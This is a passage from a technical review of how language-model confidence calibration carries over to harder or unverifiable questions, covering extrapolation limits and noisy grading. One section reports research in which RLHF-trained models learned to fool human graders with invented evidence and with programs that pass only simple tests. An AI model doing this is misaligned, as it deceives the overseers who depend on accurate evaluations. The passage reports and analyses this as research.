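| GSM8K | map from GSM8K | 6 | 2 |

A calibration map learned on the easy problems in GSM8K reduced the error on the harder ones in GSMHard, but most of the error remained. Llama's raw confidence averaged about 97% or more on both sets, so it was little help in telling the sets apart. The GSM8K map turns such a confidence into something near 82%, the model's accuracy on GSM8K. This is an improvement on GSMHard only because it is closer to the model's accuracy there, which was 35%. A map learned on GSMHard lowers confidence far too much on GSM8K.

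Ma and colleagues found that as few as 50 labeled examples can be enough to learn a useful map, and that hard sets need fewer than easy ones because they contain more confident mistakes to learn from. An expert who can mark 50 hard answers may therefore provide enough data to correct a model's confidence on similar questions. If nobody can mark any, the map has to be learned from easier questions. In this experiment, such a map removed a third of Llama's error and about a tenth of Qwen's.

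### Accuracy nearby, consistency further away

A model that becomes calibrated could be learning how often it is right on certain kinds of question, or learning to detect some internal sign that an answer is right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*.

They took ten small open models and gave them multiple-choice questions to answer directly, without written reasoning. Some questions covered university subjects, some covered medicine, and the rest were arithmetic problems that a program had generated. For each question, the researchers recorded two things. One was the model's accuracy, which they defined as the probability that it gives to the right option. The other was its *consistency*, a measure of how strongly it concentrates on a single option, right or wrong. With $M$ options and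 probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, consistency is

$$C = 1 + \frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j \log p_j.$$

It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain to pick a particular one.

The researchers then trained each model to predict its own accuracy on a question before answering it. They read the prediction from the model's internal activity rather than its text. They also held whole topics out of training. For example, the models trained on some medical fields and were tested on others, such as ophthalmology. The researchers chose the topics so that the models were about equally accurate on the training and test questions, which kept average difficulty nearly constant while the topic changed.

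On the new topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence and 0.73 for the trained models' predictions. But although the training rewarded the models only for predicting accuracy, their confidence followed consistency more closely. This was true on average across the ten models, both on medicine and on the university subjects. On the medical questions, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency.

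On arithmetic the result was the opposite, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.84 for consistency. The test questions were multiplications by a single digit, which the researchers had put in a separate category from the training questions. But the training questions included additions by a single digit and multiplications by larger numbers, so the test questions were very similar to ones the model had trained on.

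Yax and colleagues suspected that this similarity explained the difference, and tested this in two ways. First, they ran the models trained on arithmetic on the other subjects. Those models' confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and the university subjects. The confidence of models trained on those subjects followed consistency on every subject. Second, the researchers measured how far each of about 38,600 test questions was from the nearest training questions, using a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. The further away a question was, the closer confidence was to consistency and the further from accuracy, with a moderate correlation of 0.49.

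The models learned to follow consistency early in training and accuracy later. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model can read consistency from its own internal state on any question, whereas it has to learn its accuracy topic by topic, much as an outside observer would. This would explain why only consistency carries over.

### Questions a model reliably gets wrong

Consistency is a good guide to accuracy when a model's errors come from guessing, but not when the model strongly favors a wrong answer. The table shows this for a question with four options.

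| The model | Probability of the right option | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| knows the answer | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| can't decide between two options, one of them right | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| has no idea | 0.25 | 0 |
| firmly believes a wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the first three rows, consistency falls along with accuracy. In the last row, consistency is as high as in the first, but the model is almost certain to be wrong. Confidence that follows consistency can't distinguish the first row from the last. Yax and colleagues found this pattern in the medical questions, where Qwen3.5-9B was highly confident on many that it nearly always got wrong. Its confidence also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, though its accuracy on many questions did.

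The experiment kept difficulty constant, so it doesn't directly show what would happen on harder questions. That depends on how the model fails. Suppose the model answers each of 100 easy questions nearly the same way on every attempt and gets 95 right. If its answers to 100 hard questions are just as consistent but only 50 are right, confidence calibrated on the easy questions will be 45 points too high on the hard ones. If its answers to the hard questions vary between attempts, its confidence will fall along with its consistency.

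Real models seem to do some of both. Bao and colleagues found that answers to harder competition problems changed more often when the researchers rephrased the problems, but the correlation was only a little above 0.5. Without an answer key, researchers can still measure how much a model's answers vary, but they can't tell how many of the consistent answers are wrong.

Other research supports the view that consistency carries over well. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) trained models in two stages. The models first learned to predict how consistent their own answers would be on about 560,000 factual questions, which takes no labels. They then learned to predict accuracy from 1,000 labeled questions. On factual question sets that Qwen2.5-7B hadn't trained on, the average AUROC was 0.84 with both stages and 0.77 with the 1,000 labels alone.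 With labels for all 560,000 questions, the models did equally well on those sets with or without the consistency stage. But on MMLU, whose multiple-choice format was new to the models, the consistency stage still improved results.

Consistency was a poor guide on some of their datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the consistency of repeated answers gave an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. After training with the 1,000 labels, some of which came from this dataset, AUROC rose to 0.82. This fits the idea that labels from similar questions are needed to find mistakes that a model makes consistently, though Ni and colleagues don't report how many of the errors were consistent ones. Their main measure is AUROC, and their unfamiliar datasets differ mostly in topic and format, so the study doesn't show whether calibration carries over to harder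 questions.

### Would it help if accuracy carried over?

A related dispute concerns accuracy itself. If people can't mark hard questions reliably, can a model learn to answer them from easy ones? Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared three versions of a model on hard questions. One had seen easy examples with answers, one had seen hard examples with answers, and one had seen none. They measured the share of the possible gain that easy examples provided:

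$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{None}}{\text{Hard} - \text{None}}.$$

If a model is right 50% of the time with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples give 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. Across four sets of questions, from primary-school science to college-level subjects, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy examples could be the better choice when hard ones were more expensive or had more wrong labels. Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples mostly bring out knowledge the model already has.

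Kordi and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion in November 2025. They divided each question set into ten levels, using the difficulty scale they had built from the results of thousands of models. They then trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The benefit of training shrank as the gap between the training and test levels grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

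The disagreement comes partly from how the two groups measured difficulty. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures such as school grade, which poorly match difficulty for models, so some of their "hard" questions may not have been much harder for the models. This can't be the whole explanation, because they got similar results with one measure based on a model's own errors. They also reported the benefit as a share of a gain, which can be large even when the improvement is small. The two papers agree more about large gaps in difficulty, since Hase and colleagues also saw signs that the benefit declines when the test questions are much harder than the examples.

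Even if Hase and colleagues are right, a model can become more accurate on hard questions while its calibration gets worse. Suppose that training on easy questions raises a model's accuracy on hard ones from 30% to 40%, and its confidence from 60% to 85%. The model is more useful, but the gap between its confidence and its accuracy has grown from 30 points to 45. Something similar happened to the larger model that Finlay and colleagues trained on mathematics with a reward for right answers only. Its accuracy on GPQA's science questions rose from 54% to 60%, but its calibration error rose from 25 points to 40. Training with RLCR instead lowered both, accuracy to 43% and calibration error to 13 points.

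Hase and colleagues' explanation for accuracy is that easy examples can bring out knowledge of hard subjects if the model already has it. This may not apply to confidence. Calibration would carry over in the same way only if the model already had an internal signal of whether it is right that worked as well on hard questions as on easy ones. In the experiments by Yax and colleagues, the signal that carried over was consistency, which is just as high when a model firmly believes something false.

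## When can a calibration record be extended to questions without answers?

In the experiments on calibration training, researchers could grade answers to the harder questions and measure how much of the improvement carried over. Nobody can grade answers to questions that are too hard to verify, so any claim about a model's calibration on them is an inference from its record on questions that can be checked.

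Let $g(c, d)$ be the probability that an answer is right when the model gives it confidence $c$ and the question has difficulty $d$. The model is calibrated at difficulty $d$ if, for every confidence it gives at that difficulty,

$$g(c, d) = c.$$

Suppose for now that questions become harder to check as they become harder to answer, so that one scale covers both. Let $L$ be the verification limit on that scale. People can estimate $g(c, d)$ by marking answers when $d \le L$, but they can see only the confidences when $d > L$.

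In the example below, the limit lies just above level 3, and the model gives every answer at a level the same confidence.

| Level | Confidence | Accuracy, case A | Accuracy, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 (nobody can mark) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The model is calibrated at every level in case A, but overconfident by 50 points at level 4 in case B. People see the same record in both cases, and marking a million more answers at the first three levels would not help them tell which case they are in.

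Lowering the model's confidence doesn't solve the problem. If 0.60 is replaced with another number $q$, the error is $|q - 0.60|$ in case A and $|q - 0.10|$ in case B. These errors add up to at least 0.50, so one of them is at least 0.25. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. It covers any method that uses only labeled old data and unlabeled new data. If nothing is assumed about how correctness depends on the new questions, there are two situations the method can't tell apart, and its calibration error is at least 0.25 in one of them.

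Knowing the accuracy at level 4 would help but might not be enough to determine calibration. Suppose the model gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.75 and the other half 0.25, and half of all its answers are right. It may be right on 75% of the first group and 25% of the second, which is perfect calibration. Or it may be right on 25% of the first group and 75% of the second, which is a calibration error of 50 percentage points.

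### What unmarked answers can reveal

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data can be determined only if assumptions about how the data changed fix the probability of each label for each new input. This holds even for someone who knows everything about the old data, including its labels, and everything about the new data except its labels.

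Suppose two models give the same answers to every question but one. If we knew both accuracies, we would know that the model with the higher accuracy was right on that question. A method that could find the accuracy of any model could therefore also find the answers. The proof covers methods that have to work for every classifier, so knowledge about a particular model could still rule out some values for its accuracy.

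Garg and colleagues illustrate the result with two common assumptions. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Under *label shift*, the mix of labels changes, but the mix of inputs within each label stays the same. Their example uses overlapping bell curves, but a model with only two levels of confidence also illustrates the result. Suppose it gets half of the marked questions right, and gives high confidence to 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. On the unmarked questions, it gives high confidence to 42% of its answers.

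| | Marked questions | Unmarked, covariate shift | Unmarked, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with high confidence | 60% | 42% | 42% |
| Share right, high confidence | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| Share right, low confidence | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 39% | 20% |

Under covariate shift, high-confidence answers are as likely to be correct as before, but the model gives them less often. Under label shift, right and wrong answers each get high confidence at the same rate as before, so the drop from 60% to 42% in high-confidence answers must come from more wrong answers. The observations fit both assumptions, and no method can be correct under both.

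If we know that label shift is the right assumption, we can even estimate the calibration error on new data without labels. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) does this by estimating how common each class is in the new data and reweighting the old data to match. The new data must not contain classes that were missing from the old. In tests on image classifiers, the estimates were reliable, and using the true class frequencies improved them. For a language model, the assumption would be that wrong answers to hard questions get high confidence as often as wrong answers to easy ones. This is doubtful, since Mei and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised models' confidence in wrong answers, and hard questions usually take longer reasoning.

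Garg and colleagues also propose a practical method, *average thresholded confidence*:

1. Find the model's accuracy on the marked questions, say 70%.
2. Find the confidence that 70% of its answers to those questions exceed, say 0.82.
3. Count how many of its answers to the unmarked questions exceed 0.82. If 45% do, the estimated accuracy is 45%.

The method's estimate was usually within 5 points of the true accuracy when the researchers tested image classifiers on blurred photographs, or on new photographs collected in a similar way. It was less accurate when the new images showed kinds of object missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar types of animal within a familiar class. The table compares the method's average errors, in points, with those from using the classifier's mean confidence as the estimate. Mean confidence is off by the amount the classifier is overconfident or underconfident.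 The thresholds are for a version of the method that measures how spread out the classifier's probabilities are.

| Image set | Familiar kinds, mean confidence | Familiar kinds, threshold | New kinds, mean confidence | New kinds, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 10.9 | 4.2 | 21.6 | 6.6 |
| Entity-30 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 26.3 | 10.6 |
| Living-17 | 10.5 | 4.2 | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 16.1 | 10.3 | 29.9 | 18.3 |

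The threshold gave better estimates than mean confidence on every set, so unlabeled data can be useful. But its errors were largest on the new kinds, the tests closest to a situation where people have marked no similar questions. It would also give the same estimate for level 4 in cases A and B, because it uses only the confidences.

### Why the new questions must overlap with the old

Covariate shift is the assumption behind *importance weighting*, which counts some marked answers more than others so that the marked set resembles the new one. Suppose a marked set has 900 algebra questions and 100 geometry questions. The model is calibrated on algebra and overconfident by 20 points on geometry, so it is overconfident by 2 points on the whole set. If the new set is half algebra and half geometry, each geometry answer is weighted by 5 and each algebra answer by 0.56, and the estimated overconfidence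 rises to 10 points.

Let $f_{\text{marked}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{new}}(x)$ be how common questions like $x$ are in each set. For the Brier score, the identity is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[(p-y)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{marked}}\bigl[w(x)\,(p-y)^2\bigr], \qquad w(x) = \frac{f_{\text{new}}(x)}{f_{\text{marked}}(x)}.$$

Afrin and Shihab show that reweighting the marked answers to match the new set is exact if the chance of being right on a given question is the same in both sets and every kind of question in the new set also occurs in the marked set. If a kind is missing from the marked set, calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero, and there would be no marked answer to apply the weight to.

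Weighting becomes unreliable well before that point. A common formula for the number of equally weighted answers that a weighted set is worth is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i w(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The table applies it to 1,000 marked answers when half of the new questions are geometry.

| Marked geometry questions | Weight of each | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 360 |
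| 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 500 | 4 |
| 0 | undefined | none |

Large weights affect formal guarantees similarly. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where the weight is about 21 in one region and about 1 everywhere else. Bounds that depend on the largest weight are then as loose as if the whole set of labeled examples were about 21 times smaller.

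*Conformal prediction* uses past errors to construct a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, and it has the same limitation. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise. Ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 82% of the time after the researchers changed the mix of test conditions. Importance weights raised this to 91%.

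Their method also gives a weight to the new case $x$ itself, whose share of the total is

$$\frac{w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)}.$$

Weighted conformal prediction gives each new case a share of the total weight and allows for an error of any size with that probability. If the share exceeds 10%, a 90% range must include every possible value, which makes it correct but useless. One of the techniques that Tibshirani and colleagues used to estimate the weights sometimes produced infinite ones, so they kept its estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99. These limits let the calculation finish but add no information about cases unlike the marked ones.

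If we classify questions by difficulty, the marked and unmarked sets don't overlap, because every unmarked question is harder than every marked one. We can create an overlap by classifying them by topic or by the length of the model's answer instead, but then we have to assume that difficulty makes no further difference to calibration.

### If accuracy changes smoothly

Without overlap, we need an assumption about how $g$ behaves beyond the marked questions. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) propose assuming that a quantity's rate of change outside the observed range stays between the lowest and highest rates inside it. In the example with cases A and B, accuracy fell by exactly 10 points per level, so this assumption gives 0.60 at level 4 and rules out case B.

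Real records are less regular. Suppose accuracy was 0.90 at level 1, 0.85 at level 2 and 0.70 at level 3, so it fell by 5 points and then by 15. If accuracy falls by 5 to 15 points at each further level, the possible accuracies are as follows.

| Level | Levels past the last marked one | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

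A confidence of 0.60 at level 4 is then at most 5 points off. At level 7, even a confidence in the middle of the range could be 20 points too high or too low.

There is a theoretical argument for smooth change. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) starts from the idea that, when a question combines two independent ones, the chance of getting both right is the product of the separate chances. If accuracy also never rises with complexity $\kappa$, then under certain conditions it follows the law

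$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-\lambda \kappa},$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the model. Someone who had measured $\lambda$ on marked questions could calculate accuracy at any complexity. But the paper proposes this law for an ideal reasoning model, and most hard questions aren't chains of independent easy ones.

Experiments on puzzles suggest that accuracy does not always decline smoothly as problems get harder. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models' accuracy declined gradually as puzzles became more complex, then collapsed to nearly zero past a threshold that differed between models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar collapses in six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles such as Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. A record that ended just below such a threshold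 would look smooth, so the collapse could not be predicted from it.

Some of this conflict depends on how we measure difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves. Utsho and colleagues note that if each move is right with probability $p$, the chance of a fully correct solution is about $p^{\,2^n-1}$.

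| Disks | Moves | Success if 99.9% of moves are right | Success if 99.8% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 0.03% |

Accuracy collapses when plotted against the number of disks but follows the smooth law when plotted against the number of moves. So whether an assumption of smoothness holds depends on how difficulty is measured, and people would have to know the right scale before they could extrapolate.

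A collapse in accuracy need not ruin calibration. A model whose stated confidence accounted for its error rate per move could give 0.36 with ten disks and be calibrated. The puzzle studies measured accuracy, not stated confidence. They therefore show that $g$ can fall abruptly, but not whether confidence would fall with it.

### If errors keep the same cause

Scientists extrapolate with more confidence when they understand the mechanism. Pfister and Bühlmann note that gravity measured in a laboratory works well for planning a rocket launch, but that predicting a drug's effect on infants from a trial on adults needs further knowledge, because nobody fully understands the drug's mechanism. If a model made the same kinds of slips on long problems as on short ones, only more of them, its record on short problems could be extended to long ones, as the gravity measurement is to the rocket launch.

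This is plausible for proofs and calculations, where one wrong step can spoil the result and people can often check single steps even when the whole is too long to check. But the estimate has to be very precise. With five disks, the success rates of a model that gets 99.9% of moves right and one that gets 99.8% right differ by only 3 points, a gap that would take many attempts to detect. With ten disks, they differ by 23 points.

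Some evidence indicates that the causes of error also change. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed. A constant error rate per move wouldn't explain this decline, which suggests that the models approached the hardest puzzles differently.

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, the tendency to give a particular wrong answer, and variance, the tendency to give different answers. On science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since questions that need longer reasoning tend to be harder, the mix of errors seems to change with difficulty.

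The trend is somewhat reassuring, because confidence based on consistency can't detect consistent mistakes, and these made up a smaller share of errors on the questions with longer reasoning. But they can still become more common if the overall error rate rises. For example, if the error rate rises from 10% to 60% while the share due to bias falls from 70% to 40%, the error due to bias rises from 7 percentage points to 24. Hägele and colleagues needed the right answers to calculate bias, so they couldn't test whether the trend continues on questions too hard to verify.

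### If visible signs keep their meaning

Another option is to replace difficulty with something we can measure on any question, such as how often a model's repeated answers agree. If answers with 90% agreement are right 85% of the time on marked questions, we would assume the same accuracy on unmarked ones. This is covariate shift again, but the two sets can now overlap on this measure, because both will contain answers with 90% agreement.

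Some signs of this kind seem to work in very different settings. Bao and colleagues measured how often answers changed when they rephrased mathematics problems, and did the same for reading comprehension, logical deduction and general knowledge. In all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, answers changed more often on questions that more of the other models got wrong. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a calibration method based on agreement between answers, using some languages for calibration and others for testing. The method's average expected calibration error was 8 points, compared with 14 for token probabilities. Its formal guarantee doesn't hold when the language changes, so this result depended on agreement meaning roughly the same thing across languages.

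A detector's calibration can also fail to carry over to a new test. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a detector that uses a video model's internal activity to predict whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. The detector's expected calibration error was between 10 and 14 points on three familiar tests and 81 points on an outside one. On the outside test, it was right in 14% of cases with its original threshold and 87% with a threshold chosen for that test. Correcting the confidences required labels. A correction based on label shift couldn't replace them because it starts from the share of cases above the original threshold, which was wrong for the outside test.

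Agreement could fail in the same way if a model repeats the same mistake more often on harder questions, and we would have to grade some of the answers to find out.

### Where an unmarked question lies on the scale

The examples so far assume we know a question is at level 4, but researchers usually estimate difficulty from graded answers. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), exam boards typically place new questions in real exams without counting them toward the score, and use students' answers to estimate the questions' difficulty. Neither this method nor the scale Kordi and colleagues built from models' graded answers works on a question nobody can grade.

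Even when answers can be graded, a problem's measured difficulty depends on which models attempt it. Bao and colleagues split their eight reference models into two groups of four and ranked the same problems by the share of each group that failed them. The rank correlation between the two groups was 0.85 on one set of competition problems and only 0.52 on another. The correlation with human difficulty ratings was 0.54 on the first set and 0.35 on the second.

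A model's internal activity might provide a measure of difficulty that needs no grades for the new question. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that a simple linear formula could predict human difficulty ratings from this activity quite accurately, but was much less successful with difficulty for models, which the function $g$ requires. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the signal for human difficulty strengthened while the signal for model difficulty weakened. Researchers would also have to fit such a formula on questions of known difficulty, so using it past the limit would be another extrapolation.

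Uncertainty about difficulty adds to uncertainty about accuracy. In the example where accuracy falls by 5 to 15 points per level, accuracy at level 4 was between 0.55 and 0.65. If the question could be anywhere from level 4 to level 7, the range widens to 0.10 to 0.65.

The difficulty of answering a question is separate from the difficulty of verifying the answer, so thousands of questions with verified answers could be just as hard to answer as one we can't verify. This would make extrapolation easier, because we would only need to assume that a model is equally reliable on checkable and uncheckable questions that are equally hard to answer. But we would still need to know how hard the unverified question is to answer.

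### How far past the limit

Short extrapolations are safer than long ones. One level past the limit, the range of possible accuracies is narrow, and a small error in a measured error rate has had little chance to grow. Experts may also be able to label a few answers there with great effort, which nobody can do several levels past the limit. Even a few labels can help a lot. Afrin and Shihab compared simple ways to correct the confidence of language models that grade answers in eight domains, such as mathematics, programming and summarization. A correction learned from sixteen labeled answers in the new domain did harm in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for one learned from the old domain.

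There is some reason to expect that a model's accuracy does not change suddenly at the limit of what people can verify. That limit depends on people and their tools, while the point where accuracy collapses depends on the model, so it would be a coincidence if the two matched.

But the two points may not be independent. Developers also need labels to reward right answers and to train calibration, so a model gets most of its feedback on questions that a person or program can mark. The verification limit may therefore be close to the edge of what the model has practiced. If so, even questions slightly past the limit will be unfamiliar to the model, and an assumption that held between levels 2 and 3, both of which the model trained on, could fail between levels 3 and 4.

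## What changes when human judgment is no longer a reliable answer key?

As answers get harder to check, people keep grading them but make more mistakes. These mistakes follow patterns. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier findings that graders overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) explains that a person's feedback depends on what they believe about an answer. For example, when someone approves a proof they can't follow, their approval mostly reflects how the proof looks to them.

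### What wrong labels do to a calibration record

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always gives 80% confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its graders reject every wrong answer, but they also reject 15% of the right ones. They approve 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the answers, so the model looks overconfident by 12 percentage points. Grading more answers won't remove this error, because the graders will still reject 15% of the right ones. Wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam had a similar effect.

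In general, let $m$ be the true accuracy, $a$ the share of wrong answers that graders approve, and $b$ the share of right answers that they approve. The measured accuracy is

$$\text{measured} = a + (b - a)\,m.$$

In the example, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 0.85. If graders instead accept persuasive errors, $a$ is above zero and the distortion can be in the opposite direction. The table also includes graders who approve every right answer and half of the wrong ones.

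| Graders | Confidence | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | True overconfidence | Measured overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 15% of right answers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Accept half of wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Accept half of wrong answers, harder questions | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 0 |

In the last two rows, true accuracy falls by 40 points, but measured accuracy and the model's confidence both fall by only 20. The model is far more overconfident on the harder questions, yet it looks perfectly calibrated on both sets. Lenient graders can therefore hide the hard-easy effect completely.

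### Graders who accept persuasive errors

Wen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people, or a program imitating them, approve of. They chose tasks with known answers so they could check the graders.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Graders had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and graders had ten minutes to test it. The table compares the graders' performance before and after RLHF. For the passages, RLHF used either a reward learned from judgments on that task or one learned from general preferences between chatbot answers.

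| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In programming, the graders' approvals and wrong verdicts rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. The graders had typically written two or three simple tests per program, and to mimic this, the reward was based on only the two simplest tests. The model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed others. On the passages, it learned to support wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence.

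An increase like the one in the first row could hide a lot of overconfidence. If a model is right half the time and graders approve 65% of its wrong answers instead of 41%, its measured accuracy rises by 12 points even though its answers haven't improved.

These models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and graders with more time would have caught more of the errors. But people judging answers near the limit of what they can verify are in much the same position as graders with three minutes, because they can check only part of the answer.

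### When several unreliable graders are enough

If we know how often graders make each kind of mistake, we can undo the distortion by solving the formula for $m$:

$$m = \frac{\text{measured} - a}{b - a}.$$

For the graders who reject 15% of right answers, this gives 0.68 / 0.85 = 0.80, the true accuracy. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) applies the correction at each level of confidence to estimate the calibration error. It also shows when we can estimate $a$ and $b$ without knowing any correct answers.

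One grader generally isn't enough to tell how often a model is right. An approval rate of 68% could come from a perfect grader and a model that is right 68% of the time, or from many other combinations of grader and model accuracy. More graders help because we can also measure how often they agree. If their mistakes are independent, they agree more often than chance only because they are all responding to whether the answer is right. The table shows three possible explanations for the same approval rate, assuming that all graders are equally good and make independent mistakes.

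| True accuracy | Graders' mistakes | One grader approves | Two graders both approve | Three graders all approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | reject 15% of right answers | 68% | 58% | 49% |
| 60% | reject 4% of right answers, accept 26% of wrong ones | 68% | 58% | 54% |
| 68% | none | 68% | 68% | 68% |

Adding a second grader rules out the last explanation, but we need a third to distinguish between the first two. In general, three graders give seven independent frequencies, enough to find the seven unknowns: the model's accuracy and each grader's two error rates. Two graders can be enough if we split the answers into high-confidence and low-confidence groups, as long as the share of right answers differs between the groups. This gives six frequencies and six unknowns.

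A majority vote is simpler but may not remove the bias. If three graders each independently accept half of the wrong answers, the majority also accepts half of them.

Hanada and Futami tested their method on predictions from ordinary statistical models, with simulated annotators who sometimes gave wrong labels. On an income dataset, the expected calibration error was 6.6 points before any adjustment. Adjusting the predictions to match the uncorrected labels raised it to 9.2, while using the corrected labels lowered it to 0.8. With the correction, adjusting the predictions bin by bin reduced the error on all four datasets, but another form of adjustment increased it on one.

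Another test used real human labels for photographs of animals and vehicles. Calibrating to the average of three people's labels reduced the apparent error from 2.8 points to 0.5, but made calibration against the reference labels worse. Anyone who saw only the human labels would have thought the adjustment had worked.

The method makes two assumptions that are especially doubtful near the verification limit. One is that graders' mistakes are independent once we know whether the answer is right, but a persuasive error may deceive all of them. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and three graders approve every right answer and the same half of the wrong ones. They agree on every answer and approve 80% of them, so the method would estimate that the graders are perfect and the model is right 80% of the time.

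The other assumption is that a grader's error rates don't depend on the model's confidence. If confident answers sound more assertive, graders may accept more of the wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 75% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. It would look perfectly calibrated at that level if graders accepted all of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

Even when both assumptions hold, the correction becomes unstable as graders get worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they approve 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, $b - a$ is 0.10, so a 2-point error in the measured accuracy becomes a 20-point error in the estimate. When $b$ equals $a$, the verdicts contain no information about whether answers are right.

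Lang and Forré suggest modeling what the grader believes. In an experiment they cite, people watching a video thought a robot hand was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of it. Someone who knew about this mistake could infer that the viewers approved of holding the ball. The same approach could work for proofs if we knew which errors a grader would miss. Lang and Forré prove that feedback can reveal what people value if the model of their beliefs is complete enough. But they note that nobody can yet describe human beliefs precisely, and their proposal for approximating those beliefs is untested.

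### Confidence that predicts approval

Wrong labels do more damage if developers train on them. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, one that rewards honest probabilities, but the probabilities are about whatever the labels record. If $v$ is 1 when the grader approves and 0 otherwise, the expected score $\mathbb{E}[(p - v)^2]$ is lowest at

$$p = \Pr(v = 1) = a + (b - a)\,m,$$

where $m$ is now the chance that this particular answer is right. The model learns the chance of approval. That equals the chance of being right if graders make no mistakes, or if their two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. With graders who accept half of the wrong answers, the ideal confidence for an answer with a 20% chance of being right is 0.60. A perfect score in training would then mean overconfidence of 40 points.

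RLCR, the calibration training described earlier, has the same problem if its reward uses a person's verdict instead of the correct label. The model then does best when its confidence equals the chance that the person will approve its answer. It can also get a higher reward by giving answers that people are more likely to approve, even if those answers are no more likely to be correct. This was less of a concern in the mathematics experiments, because a program compared the answers with a key.

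*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why training only on questions that people can mark correctly may not avoid the problem.

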